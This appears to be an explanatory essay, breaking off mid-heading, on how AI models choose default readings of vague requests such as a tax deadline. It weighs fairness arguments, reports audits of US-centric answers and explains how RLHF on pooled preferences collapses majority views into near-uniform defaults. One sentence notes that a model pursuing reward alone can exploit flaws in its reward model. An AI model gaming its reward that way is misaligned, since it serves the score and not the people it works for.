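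Sunstein considers a default for married names that would match what most American couples do, changing the wife's name and leaving the husband's alone. He rejects it as discriminatory and thinks a court would almost certainly find it unconstitutional. An AI assistant faces a similar choice when someone asks for thank-you cards signed with a newly married couple's "new names". The likeliest reading may be that the wife has taken her husband's name. An assistant that always assumed this would often be right, but it would also repeat an expectation that many people reject. A company might have good reason to avoid the most common reading here, even if nobody lost much time correcting it.

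### Priority to the worst served

The "priority view," named by the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. It gives one reason to set w, the weight on minority users' losses in the expected-cost comparison, above 1.

But someone who gets a bad answer to one question isn't necessarily badly off. A wealthy American banker living in Paris is in the minority of people asking the tax question, but probably has an accountant. The American default might help a cleaner in Ohio who has two jobs and little time to answer clarifying questions. Parfit's view is usually about how people's lives go as a whole, so it doesn't clearly favor the banker. It more strongly favors people whose requests an assistant often misreads, or who have fewer other ways to get help.

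### Weighing complaints one by one

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a way to compare policies without adding up losses across people. Scanlon argues that an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that would permit it. To decide whether a person's objection is reasonable, we compare it with other individuals' objections to the alternatives. In his best-known example, Jones, a technician, is trapped by equipment in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him immediately would interrupt a World Cup match that a very large number of people are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him, because no single viewer's complaint about missing part of the match is as strong as his.

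Suppose again that a misreading does a user 10 units of harm and a question does 1. Giving everyone the American deadline leaves a British user 9 units worse off than asking would, while asking leaves an American 1 unit worse off. The British user has the stronger complaint, so the assistant should ask. The result would be the same if 999 of the 1,000 users were American, although asking would then do 1,000 units of harm in total to prevent a single harm of 10.

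Many philosophers think the number of people affected must matter in a case like this, particularly when the larger loss is a late-filing penalty and not torture. One reply is to judge the policy by what each person can expect from it in advance, as Johann Frick and some other followers of Scanlon do for policies that involve risk. Someone who doesn't know which of her requests an assistant will misread might accept a rare mistake in return for hundreds of quick answers. The reply is weaker if she already knows that most of the misread requests will be hers.

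### Giving each reading a chance

A lottery avoids favoring the same group every time. In a standard philosophical example, a boat can reach either five people on one rock or one person on another. Some philosophers have considered a weighted lottery, which gives the group of five a five-in-six chance of rescue and the lone person a one-in-six chance. An assistant could choose readings the same way, giving the American deadline 60 percent of the time, the British one 15 percent of the time, and so on.

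It would make many more mistakes. An American would get the right deadline 60 percent of the time, a British user 15 percent, and a Canadian or an Australian 10 percent. The assistant would misread about 600 of the 1,000 people, including about 240 Americans, compared with 400 people if it always gave the American deadline. The British user would gain a small chance of getting the right deadline but couldn't tell whether she had.

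A lottery makes most sense when people need the same thing and only some of them can have it. The boat can't go to both rocks, but an assistant can give the British deadline to one person without taking the American one away from another. If it can find out what each user means, it doesn't need a lottery. Random choice is easier to defend when mistakes do little harm and variety is useful in itself. If people ask for a picture of "a wedding", an assistant could show different kinds of wedding in proportion to how often people mean them, and someone who wanted another kind would see at once that the picture was wrong.

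### Treating people as individuals

Someone might object that a population default treats them as a statistic, since the assistant acts on what other people mean. A personalized reading can provoke the same objection if it relies on what people with similar names or spelling tend to mean. The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson describes more precisely what we owe people in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013). He argues that when we judge someone, we should give reasonable weight to evidence of how they have shaped their life through their choices, if that evidence is relevant and reasonably available. We also shouldn't make judgments about their choices in a way that belittles their ability to choose for themselves.

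This account allows an assistant to use statistics. If a new user sends the tax question with no history or location, an assistant that relies on what most users mean isn't ignoring anything about her. If she had set her region to the UK, giving her the American deadline would ignore that setting. Guessing from her surname that she files in India, despite the setting, would be worse. So the objection is partly about which evidence the assistant uses, and it can apply to either policy.

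The strongest evidence about an individual may also be the most private. An assistant could learn a lot about how a user has shaped her life by reading her email, but she might prefer that it occasionally misread her requests instead. Eidelson's condition that the evidence be reasonably available allows for that preference. For many vague requests, such as those that don't specify which Rochester the user means, it also seems strained to call a wrong guess disrespectful. The user can complain that the guess was inaccurate, but she may not care whether it came from statistics.

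### Autonomy and the burden of being asked

Users have the final say on what they meant, so it seems respectful to ask them. This matters most when the choice should be the user's own, even if the assistant could guess it. Sunstein thinks, for example, that voters should be actively involved in choosing a party, even though a system that automatically voted for the party they supported last time might usually be right. Similarly, an assistant asked to "Write to my senator about the gun bill" shouldn't assume that the user shares the majority's opinion, or infer her opinion from her past conversations and argue for it without checking.

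In *Affording Choice*, a review of Sunstein's 2014 book on the subject, Doerfler replies that real choices often fall short of this ideal. People vote on likability or out of habit, and those with too many decisions to make tend to choose whatever is familiar. Doerfler also endorses Sunstein's point that forcing people to choose can itself be paternalistic. Someone who uses a GPS has decided to let it pick the route, and making her compare the options would override that decision. Similarly, a user who writes "just pick one" has already exercised her autonomy.

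The burden of choosing also falls unevenly. Sunstein quotes the economist Esther Duflo, who argues that richer people need to take less responsibility for their own lives because others have already made many decisions for them. The Regulatory Review's *Active Choosing versus Default Rules*, a report of a talk by Sunstein, gives the example of the American school lunch program, where many poor children weren't getting free meals because the application was too difficult. When school districts began enrolling eligible children automatically, up to 250,000 more got free lunches.

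Defaults can also disadvantage poorer people. In the British savings plan, employees with lower incomes were more likely to stay at the unusually high default contribution rate. Doerfler adds that automatic purchases and payments are less attractive to someone who has to think about the timing of a $20 expense. So defaults aren't necessarily fairer to poorer people than asking is. An extra question from an assistant may be trivial for a fast typist at a desk but tiring for someone who is writing in a second language or has difficulty using a keyboard. That person may also find it harder to notice and correct a wrong default.

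### When the same people keep losing

A more serious objection to the most common reading concerns its effect over many requests. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano discusses a related problem, that of persistent minorities, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). A persistent minority is a group that loses nearly every vote because its members' views or interests differ from those of most other citizens. Its members have equal votes, but other people's judgments determine almost all the laws they live under. Christiano argues that this fails to treat them as equals, even if the majority means well and doesn't oppress them.

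Suppose 1,000 people each send an assistant 20 vague requests, and the assistant always chooses the most common reading, which is wrong for 30 percent of users each time. There will be 6,000 misreadings. If they are independent, so that being misread once makes a user no more likely to be misread again, each user will be misread about 6 times on average. Around 5 percent will be misread 10 or more times, and almost certainly no one will be misread all 20 times. If the misreadings are fully correlated, the same 300 people are misread all 20 times and the other 700 never are.

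| 1,000 users, 20 requests each, 6,000 misreadings in total | Misreadings per user |
|---|---|
| Independent | About 6 for everyone, on average |
| Partly correlated | 12 on average for 300 people, about 3.4 for the other 700 |
| Fully correlated | 20 for 300 people, none for the other 700 |

The average is 6 in all three cases, but the total harm may be greater when the misreadings fall on the same people, because someone who gets 20 wrong answers in a row will probably stop using the assistant. And even if each misreading does the same harm, the 300 people can complain that they bear all the harm of a policy that benefits everyone else.

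Correlated misreadings can also undermine a default that passes the asking threshold. Suppose the assistant misreads only 5 percent of users on each request, and a misreading again does 10 units of harm and a question does 1. Over 20 requests, the default does an average of 10 units of harm per user, and asking does 20. If the misreadings are independent, everyone can expect to do better with the default, although about 8 percent will do worse by chance. If they are fully correlated, the same 50 of every 1,000 users are misread every time, and each suffers 200 units of harm so that the other 950 can avoid 20. Those 50 could not have expected to gain from the default, so the argument that everyone would accept it in advance no longer works.

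The comparison with voting has limits. A minority user can often get the right answer by adding "in the UK", whereas someone who loses a vote still has to obey the law. This makes a default reading less serious than a law, provided that the user knows what to add. But a country usually needs one law for everybody, which gives the majority some excuse for imposing its choice, while an assistant rarely needs to give everyone the same answer.

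Federal systems help some persistent minorities by creating smaller units in which they are the majority. An assistant could similarly use a separate default for each region setting, which would work well for readings that depend on geography. But each region would still have its own minorities, such as an American in Paris whose deadline would be read the French way.

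## Whose reading do assistants use now when a request is vague?

Using the most common reading for everyone requires knowing which reading that is. AI companies generally don't publish figures on what people mean by vague requests, so researchers have sent models requests with a detail missing and recorded how the models filled it in. Comparing the results with figures on where users live gives a rough test of whether today's defaults suit those users.

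### Which country's rules?

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, ran the test closest to the tax example. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed anything that would identify a country. Seven models, four American and three Chinese, answered each prompt in English and in Chinese. They ran each prompt with no system prompt (the developer's instructions that a model receives before the user's message), with one asking for a direct and concise answer, and with one demanding a single answer, for a total of 2,520 responses. An annotator fluent in both languages read every response without knowing which model wrote it and recorded whose rules it mainly used.

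When they had to give a single answer, the models used American rules in 74.5 percent of responses to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3 percent of responses to Chinese prompts. The table combines all seven models.

| Prompt language and instruction | United States | China | Another country | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no system prompt | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
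| English, direct and concise | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
| English, single answer | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Chinese, no system prompt | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Chinese, direct and concise | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| Chinese, single answer | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

In English, the models defaulted strongly to American rules only when they had to give a single answer. Otherwise, about a quarter of responses used American rules alone, and nearly three quarters compared several countries or described general principles. In Chinese, the models used China's rules about half the time, whatever the instructions. The single-answer condition could arise in practice, since a company building a voice assistant or a customer-service bot might well ask for one short answer.

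The language of the prompt mattered more than where the developer was based. When they had to give a single answer in English, the Chinese models used American rules 81 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the American models. The American models never used American rules when they had to give a single answer in Chinese. All seven models showed the same pattern, though its strength varied. Across the three conditions, Gemini 3 Flash used American rules for 54 percent of English prompts, compared with 25 percent for GPT-5.4.

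Language is some evidence of where a person lives, so a different default for each language isn't necessarily a mistake. The Chinese prompts used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and one contained the mainland's legal term for an administrative appeal. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer ChatGPT or Claude in mainland China, so many of the people who use these assistants in Chinese probably live elsewhere. The most common reading among all Chinese speakers could therefore be the wrong default for those who use a particular assistant.

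Real requests would often give the models more context than these prompts, which read like headings and had no conversation around them. An app may also supply the user's approximate location or notes from earlier chats. Wang and Suresh tested only two languages, and they can't separate the effect of the language itself from the effects of the translation or of hidden instructions that AI companies add. The labels seem fairly reliable, since a second annotator relabeled 150 responses and agreed with the first on 83 percent.

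The audit also did not measure what happened to people who relied on the models' assumptions. Without a system prompt, at most 28 percent of the English responses would have given a British user only another country's rules, compared with at least 75 percent when the models were instructed to give a single answer. Nobody knows how many British users would notice. Wang and Suresh cite a 2026 magazine report of accountants correcting AI tax advice that applied American rules to Canadians, so the problem does affect some taxpayers, but the report does not show how often.

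### Local facts in twelve languages

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions whose answers depend on the place, such as "When does the tax year end?" Annotators supplied the correct answers for 49 places where people speak those languages, including Mexico and Mali.

The researchers measured bias toward the United States in the 11 languages other than English. They counted how often a response included the American answer and subtracted how often the American and local answers would match by coincidence. For example, a model that gives 21 as the legal drinking age in Indonesian may simply be right, because Indonesia has the same limit. The American answer appeared 50 percent of the time on average, 24 percentage points more than the 26 percent that coincidence would explain. The difference ranged from about zero for Falcon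 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

This sounds worse than it is, because it includes responses that also gave the right local answer. In 17.5 percent of responses, the model gave the local answer and added the American one, for instance by listing +1 as well as +82 when someone asked in Korean for their international dialing code. The American answer replaced the local one in only 6.5 percent. For example, when asked in French when the constitution was signed, the model described the signing of the US Constitution in 1787. In another 8.7 percent, the model gave an American answer that is right for some speakers of the language but not others. For Spanish speakers, for example, 911 is the correct emergency number in Mexico but not in Spain, which uses 112.

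The counting method may also explain why Wang and Suresh saw so few American answers in Chinese. They labeled each response by the main country whose rules it used, so adding an American example to a Chinese answer wouldn't necessarily change the label.

Listing several answers is a form of explicit deference, but it isn't neutral if the same country is always on the list. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions listed more answers than versions without that training, and that bias toward the US rose with the number of answers. Naming the country in the question didn't always help. Among the more accurate models, those that made fewer mistakes tended to give the American answer in a larger share of them. A language model graded all the responses, and human reviewers agreed with it on 92 percent of a sample of 80.

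### Favoring larger countries

Mor-Lan and colleagues also measured which countries the models favor among those that share a language. For each country c, they calculated

B(c) = observed share of answers that match c / expected share.

The expected share is the one c would have if the model favored no country, so a score above 1 means c gets more than that. Suppose three countries share a language and have different answers to every question, so each has an expected share of one third. If a model gives country A's answer 50 percent of the time, B's 30 percent and C's 20 percent, the countries' scores are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6.

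In Spanish, the models favored the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In English, they favored the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia. In French, they favored France over Haiti, Congo and Mali. On average across the models, a country's score rose by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in its number of speakers.

This looks like a population default. If a model has to give one answer to everyone who asks a question in Spanish, Mexico's answer will be right for far more people than Honduras's. A model could learn this default without anyone choosing it, because larger countries tend to produce more of its training text.

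But the models favor large countries much less than a population default would. A strict population default would give country A's answer every time, for scores of 3, 0 and 0. A model that answered in proportion to population would still give a country with 100 million speakers ten times the score of one with 10 million. In the trend across the 32 models, the gap between two such countries is only 0.19.

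Whether this is a bias depends on whether countries or people should count equally. Mor-Lan and colleagues treat equal representation of countries as neutral, so they count any tilt toward Mexico as a departure from neutrality. Someone who thinks each person should count equally could reply that Honduras already gets more than its share. On either view, a Honduran is more likely than a Mexican to receive another country's answer.

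Population explains only about 41 percent of the variation between countries. Western countries such as Spain and France also tend to score highly. The population figures count everyone in each country who speaks the language, whether or not they use AI, so the models could track the number of speakers and still fit their actual users badly.

### American English by default

Models show a similar default in the English they write, which researchers have traced to the training data. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms that differ in spelling or vocabulary and looked for them at each stage of building a model.

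American forms were more common in all six of the large text collections examined, which developers use for a model's initial training. The American share of spellings was 73 percent in Wikipedia and 87 percent in a collection of books, with the other four in between. In 21 datasets that developers use later to teach models to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, 76 percent of the forms were American. The share was 81 percent in the datasets of preferences and safety judgments.

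American forms also have a technical advantage. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and nearly all the tokenizers in the study (the programs that split the text) use more tokens for British forms. The difference was under 6 percent for spelling but between 13 and 19 percent for vocabulary. StableLM 2, a model from a British company, splits these words exactly as GPT-4 does, apparently because its developer reused an American tokenizer. In a further test, all ten models gave the American version of a sentence a higher probability, even when the British version had the same number of tokens.

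Nayeem and Rafiei then had ten models answer questions in about 50 words. Their classifier, which was 93 percent accurate on news articles, labeled 66 to 79 percent of the answers as closer to American than to British English. Asking for British English lowered that share by very different amounts depending on the model. On informal questions, it fell from 69 to 30 percent for Llama 3.3 but only from 73 to 67 percent for StableLM 2.

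A spelling default rarely makes an answer wrong. A British user who asks for a cover letter may have to change a few words, which is a much smaller problem than a late-filing penalty. The study is more useful as a sign that a default can stay close to the training text. American forms made up about three quarters of the later training data, and American English dominated the answers to a similar degree. The match could be partly coincidental, since one figure is for word forms and the other is for whole answers. It also doesn't follow that American spelling in the data leads a model to assume American law.

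### Who default answers suit

Older evidence suggests that defaults also favor people of a certain age, income and culture. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) took 3,580 requests from datasets that researchers use to compare models. Three models all classified 1,881 of them as needing more context. The answer to "Is coffee good for you?", for instance, may be different for someone with high blood pressure.

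One study collected GPT-4o's default answers to requests where a trait of the user mattered, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant each answer was to different kinds of people. The ratings were higher for people from Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. This resembles a bias toward what psychologists call WEIRD societies, which are Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.

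Malaviya and colleagues treat the finding as tentative. They asked people to rate 25 answers for each of three traits, and these ratings correlated moderately with Gemini's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but only weakly for income (0.28). Gemini's ratings may themselves reflect stereotypes about what people on low incomes want to know. Both models are also more than two years old.

They also found that context can change which model people prefer. Without any context, human judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49 percent to 40, with the rest tied. When both the models and the judges had details about the user and what she wanted, the judges preferred GPT-4o by 53 percent to 33. The ranking also flipped for a second pair of models, but not for a third.

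Gemini remained ahead when the judges had the context but the answers were written without it, so GPT-4o probably gained mostly by using the context better. A comparison without context can therefore favor a model that serves particular people less well. A judge without context must also imagine who is asking, and she may well imagine someone like herself.

### Where the users live

Most of the public figures on users come from OpenAI and cover only ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues) reports that about 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. OpenAI's summary of the same research, *How people are using ChatGPT*, reports that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

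In February 2026, India had 100 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, second only to the United States, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*. By November it had overtaken the United States. The head of OpenAI's Indian business gave the new ranking in an interview but did not give a current number of users, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) notes. If India has more users than the United States, Americans must make up less than half of the total. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that more than half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic.

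These figures make an American default look doubtful for ChatGPT's users as a whole. To choose a default for people who write in English, we would also need to know how many of them live in each country. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) ranks countries by messages per person but doesn't give the number of users in each, and it excludes business accounts. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek may have quite different users.

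As an illustration, if 45 percent of an assistant's users wrote in English and 15 percent of all users were Americans writing in English, one in three people writing in English would be American. The American reading of a tax question could still be the most common one, but it would misread two thirds of the people who asked. If Indians writing in English were 16 percent of all users, the Indian reading would be the better population default, but it would misread nearly as many. If a misreading is ten times as bad as a clarifying question, the assistant should ask in either case, because both shares are far below the 90 percent needed to answer without asking. A weighted lottery, which would give the American answer a third of the time to match the share of Americans, would cause even more misreadings than always giving the most common answer.

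### Which population should count?

A company could take its reference population from the people who wrote the training text, the raters it pays to compare answers, or its users. These groups can differ widely. Text in languages other than English made up only about 8 percent of the initial training data for Meta's Llama 3, as Wang and Suresh point out, while more than half of ChatGPT's users mainly write in those languages. The comparison is rough because it involves two companies, but the gap is very large.

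Training data is also a sample of text rather than of people. A government website or a prolific blogger contributes far more to it than a farmer who never posts anything, although the farmer may well ask an assistant about crop insurance.

Less is public about the raters. Wang and Suresh suggest that feedback from people based in the United States may reinforce American defaults, but they rely on earlier research for this, and their audit couldn't test it. American forms have an 81 percent share in preference data, but the dialect of a text doesn't show where the person judging it lives. The worry is still reasonable, because a rater in Ohio who sees "15 April" may approve the answer without noticing that the date depends on the country, and training can turn many such approvals into a default.

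Users have the final say on what they meant, so their reading should take priority. What a web author or a rater would have meant is only evidence of what users mean, though it may be the best evidence available for a rare request or a new service with no users yet. Raters can also judge whether an answer is clear or accurate without sharing the user's situation. But if the company learns that most people sending a request mean something different from what the raters assumed, it has no reason to keep the raters' reading.

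However, user data goes out of date. ChatGPT's Indian audience doubled between January and November 2026, so a default that suited its users in January could have been wrong for the largest group by November.

A default can also shape the data that a company later uses to check it. If an assistant keeps giving people in Nairobi American answers, some of them will stop using it, and a larger share of the remaining users will be American. ChatGPT's rapid growth in Africa suggests that American answers haven't driven people away in general, but people could keep using it to write emails and stop asking it about tax. The company would then see few tax questions from Kenya and conclude that its American default suited nearly everyone who asked.

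## How does training on pooled preferences settle the default?

A language model's earliest defaults come from its training text. Developers then train it on people's judgments of its answers, usually treating those judgments as if they all came from one person. Training on these pooled judgments can turn the preference of a modest majority of raters into a default that the model follows almost every time.

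### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that can already answer requests and have it write two answers to each of many requests. A rater picks the better answer in each pair, and the developers collect these choices.

They then fit a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score, or reward. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If two answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

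P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The predicted split between two answers depends only on the gap between their rewards, and a gap of zero means an even split. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Suppose raters compare "15 April" with "31 January" as answers to the tax question, and 60 percent prefer "15 April", the American date. The gap that reproduces this split is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

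Finally, the developers adjust the original model so that its answers earn more reward. A model that pursues reward alone can end up exploiting flaws in the reward model, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, write the objective as

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model).

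KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and β is the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1 (see the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026).

### How a modest majority becomes a near-uniform default

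If the starting model gives the two dates equally often, training changes the odds of "15 April" from even to 1.5^(1/β). At β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the model gives the American date 60 percent of the time, as the raters would. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives it about 98 percent of the time.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
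|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse. With no penalty, the model would always give the answer that a 51 percent majority prefers. This happens even without errors in the reward model, which in this example describes the raters perfectly. Developers can limit this effect by stopping training before the model reaches the optimal solution, but training still moves the model toward the same lopsided target.

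A strong penalty has a different drawback, because it preserves whatever the starting model did. Suppose the starting model gives the American date 75 percent of the time, and 60 percent of raters prefer the British one. At β = 1, the trained model still gives the American date 67 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent at β = 0.1. A stronger penalty therefore favors the meanings used by the people who wrote the training text over those preferred by most raters, though neither group necessarily resembles the users.

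Halpern and colleagues note that several prominent projects have also reduced each comparison to a majority vote before training, discarding the split as noise. A 60–40 division then enters training as if all the raters had agreed, so even β = 1 no longer gives 60 percent. Disagreement is common enough for this to matter. Xiao and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which trained raters disagreed with each other or with researchers on between 23 and 37 percent of comparisons.

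Tests on older models show some of the expected narrowing. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) compared models' answers to multiple-choice opinion questions with people's answers, using a distance that is 0 when the two distributions are identical. For one version of Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 before this kind of training to 0.53 after it. For GPT-3 it barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.42, and on a personality questionnaire GPT-3's answers moved closer to people's. Because the questions were about opinions, the results don't show that training also narrows how a model reads vague requests.

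To fix this, Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety. In theory, the trained model then gives each answer as often as the reward model's probabilities imply, regardless of the starting model. They had to restrict the method to text that resembles natural language. In tests, it reduced the mismatch with those probabilities by 29 percent for Llama-2-7B and 41 percent for the smaller OPT-1.3B.

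But matching means choosing a reading at random, weighted by how many users intend it. If 60 percent of users are American and 40 percent are British, matching would misread the date for 48 percent of them, compared with about 40 percent for a model that had collapsed onto the American reading. If an assistant has to choose one reading with no other evidence, collapse is close to the best it can do.

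The main harm is to the decision about whether the assistant should ask or choose an answer itself. Suppose it should ask whenever the majority's share is below 90 percent, and the true share is 60 percent, but the trained model says "15 April" 98 percent of the time. A developer who estimated the share from the model's answers would wrongly conclude that the assistant needn't ask.

### When the majority's choice loses

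Raters usually see more than two kinds of answer to a vague request, so the most popular kind doesn't always get the highest reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to another from the same set.

Suppose the model can answer the tax question with "15 April", with a list of deadlines that covers every rater's country, or with "Which country?" The 60 percent of raters who are American prefer the date, then the list, then the question. The other 40 percent prefer the list, then the question, and rank the date last because it is wrong for them.

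| Answer | Preferred to "15 April" | Preferred to the list | Preferred to the question | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "15 April" | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| List of deadlines | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| "Which country?" | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

The list earns a reward about 0.3 higher than the plain date, although most raters prefer the plain date. With β = 0.1 and a model that was equally likely to give either answer before training, the trained model would list deadlines about 95 percent of the time. Pooled training can therefore teach a model to cover several readings instead of choosing the most common one. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favors broadly acceptable answers over answers that a narrow majority prefers. This might be one reason why the instruction-trained models in Mor-Lan and colleagues' tests tended to list several answers.

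But the list's win depends on which answers are compared. If the developers leave out "Which country?", the date beats the list by 60 to 40, even though no rater had put the question first. The date also wins, with 0.60, if the set contains four versions of the list that raters like equally. Each version then scores only 0.58, because it is mostly compared with near-copies of itself. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this could easily happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors, though someone still has to decide what counts as close.

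If developers reduce each comparison to a majority vote, the date also wins, because it wins both of its comparisons. Ranking options by how many others they beat is known as the Copeland rule. The same raters with the same opinions can therefore produce either default, depending on how the developers prepare the data.

The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score each answer independently. A real reward model has to score answers to requests that no rater has seen, so what it learns from one request affects how it scores answers to others. If raters repeatedly prefer American answers about tax, it might also favor American answers about tenancy law. Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases in which a model restricted in this way ranks the worse of two answers higher, even though every rater agrees which is better.

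### What a comparison doesn't record

A comparison shows which answer a rater prefers, but not by how much. Suppose that reading a list of deadlines carries a penalty of 0.2 for everyone, while a wrong date carries a penalty of 10. If raters see only "15 April" and the list, the 60 percent who are American will choose the date to save a little reading. The reward model will then score the date higher, even though its average penalty is 4.0 and the list's is 0.2.

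Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is federal aid for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which saves them a little time but seriously harms students who need the money. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from users' comparisons of responses, however many it has. They also warn that giving full weight to strong feelings could let people with extreme preferences dominate.

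In their terms, a rater's income or country is "hidden context", meaning something that affects her choice but that the reward model never receives. They suggest giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range would show that "15 April" suits some people very well and others very badly. When they tested the method on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness, it detected the conflict without being given any information about it. Choosing answers by the low end of their range also cut the share of test cases in which the reward model favored a harmful answer from 25 to 13 percent, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent. For the tax question, choosing this way would probably favor the list.

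Better questions could recover some of what is missing. Halpern and colleagues report that under certain conditions, two comparisons from each rater, instead of one, are enough to identify the different types of rater in a population. Raters can also describe in words preferences that a choice between two answers can't express, such as wanting the American date by default and the British one on request. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed written instructions for an AI model from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Many of these people distinguished between what the model should do "by default" and what it should do "if requested".

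### Three ways to preserve disagreement

Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways a model could reflect people's differences instead of averaging them. They were thinking mainly about questions with no single correct answer, but each approach also suggests how to handle vague requests.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers at once. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. For the tax question, it would list the deadlines for every country that a share of users above some cutoff might mean. Developers would need to survey users about what they mean and choose the cutoff. A cutoff of 5 percent would include Britain, Canada and Australia but leave out most other countries, while a lower one would make everybody read a longer list. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*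 (2026) describes how a single small model can learn to give several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed a group of models and another to combine their answers.

A steerable model takes on a perspective when someone specifies it. If a user's region setting is the UK, for example, the model gives the British deadline. Developers must decide which settings to allow, and they need examples or a scoring method to check that the model's answers fit each one. The majority loses very little, since an American still gets "15 April", but this doesn't help a British user whose location the assistant doesn't know. Sorensen and colleagues point out that broad categories can also lead to stereotyping.

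Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. For the tax question, this is the weighted lottery again, and the assistant would misread more people than if it always gave the American date. This approach also requires figures for how often people mean each reading, which rarely exist for open-ended requests. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for tasks such as simulating a population's survey responses, but think it may be undesirable in settings such as customer support.

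### Protecting the worst-served group

Developers can also change which group's satisfaction training tries to increase. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first show why pooling fails small groups. They prove that the pooled reward differs from a group's own reward by at least a minimum amount, which is larger for groups that make up less of the data and have more distinctive preferences.

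In one test, most raters wanted positive movie reviews and didn't care about length, while a minority wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. A model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored length. It could have satisfied both groups, because a review can be both short and positive.

Their alternative fits a reward model for each group of raters and trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. It estimates the groups from patterns in the comparisons, so the developers don't have to define them by nationality or age. In tests on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, it met this goal better than existing methods did.

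How much the majority loses when a model is trained for the worst-off group depends on whether one response can suit everyone. Suppose the model must give either the American or the British date to a population of 600 Americans and 400 British users. Always giving the American date misreads 400 people. Training for the worst-off group would push the model toward giving each date half the time, which misreads 500 people (300 Americans and 200 British users). If the model can ask which country the user means, everyone can get the right date, and Americans have only the small inconvenience of answering a question. In both cases, the size of the worst-off group doesn't affect the objective, so a group of ten users could be enough to make the model ask everyone that question.

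A group's size still matters in practice because a reward model needs data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that the worst-off-group method served a minority less well as the minority's share of the comparisons shrank, so the method is least reliable for the small groups that need it most.

Group-robust training, which Ramesh and colleagues developed in 2024, applies the same principle without a separate reward model. During training, it gives more weight to whichever group the model fits worst. This requires a group label for every comparison, and a company that labels raters by country would still overlook the preferences of an American living in Paris.

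### Keeping several reward models

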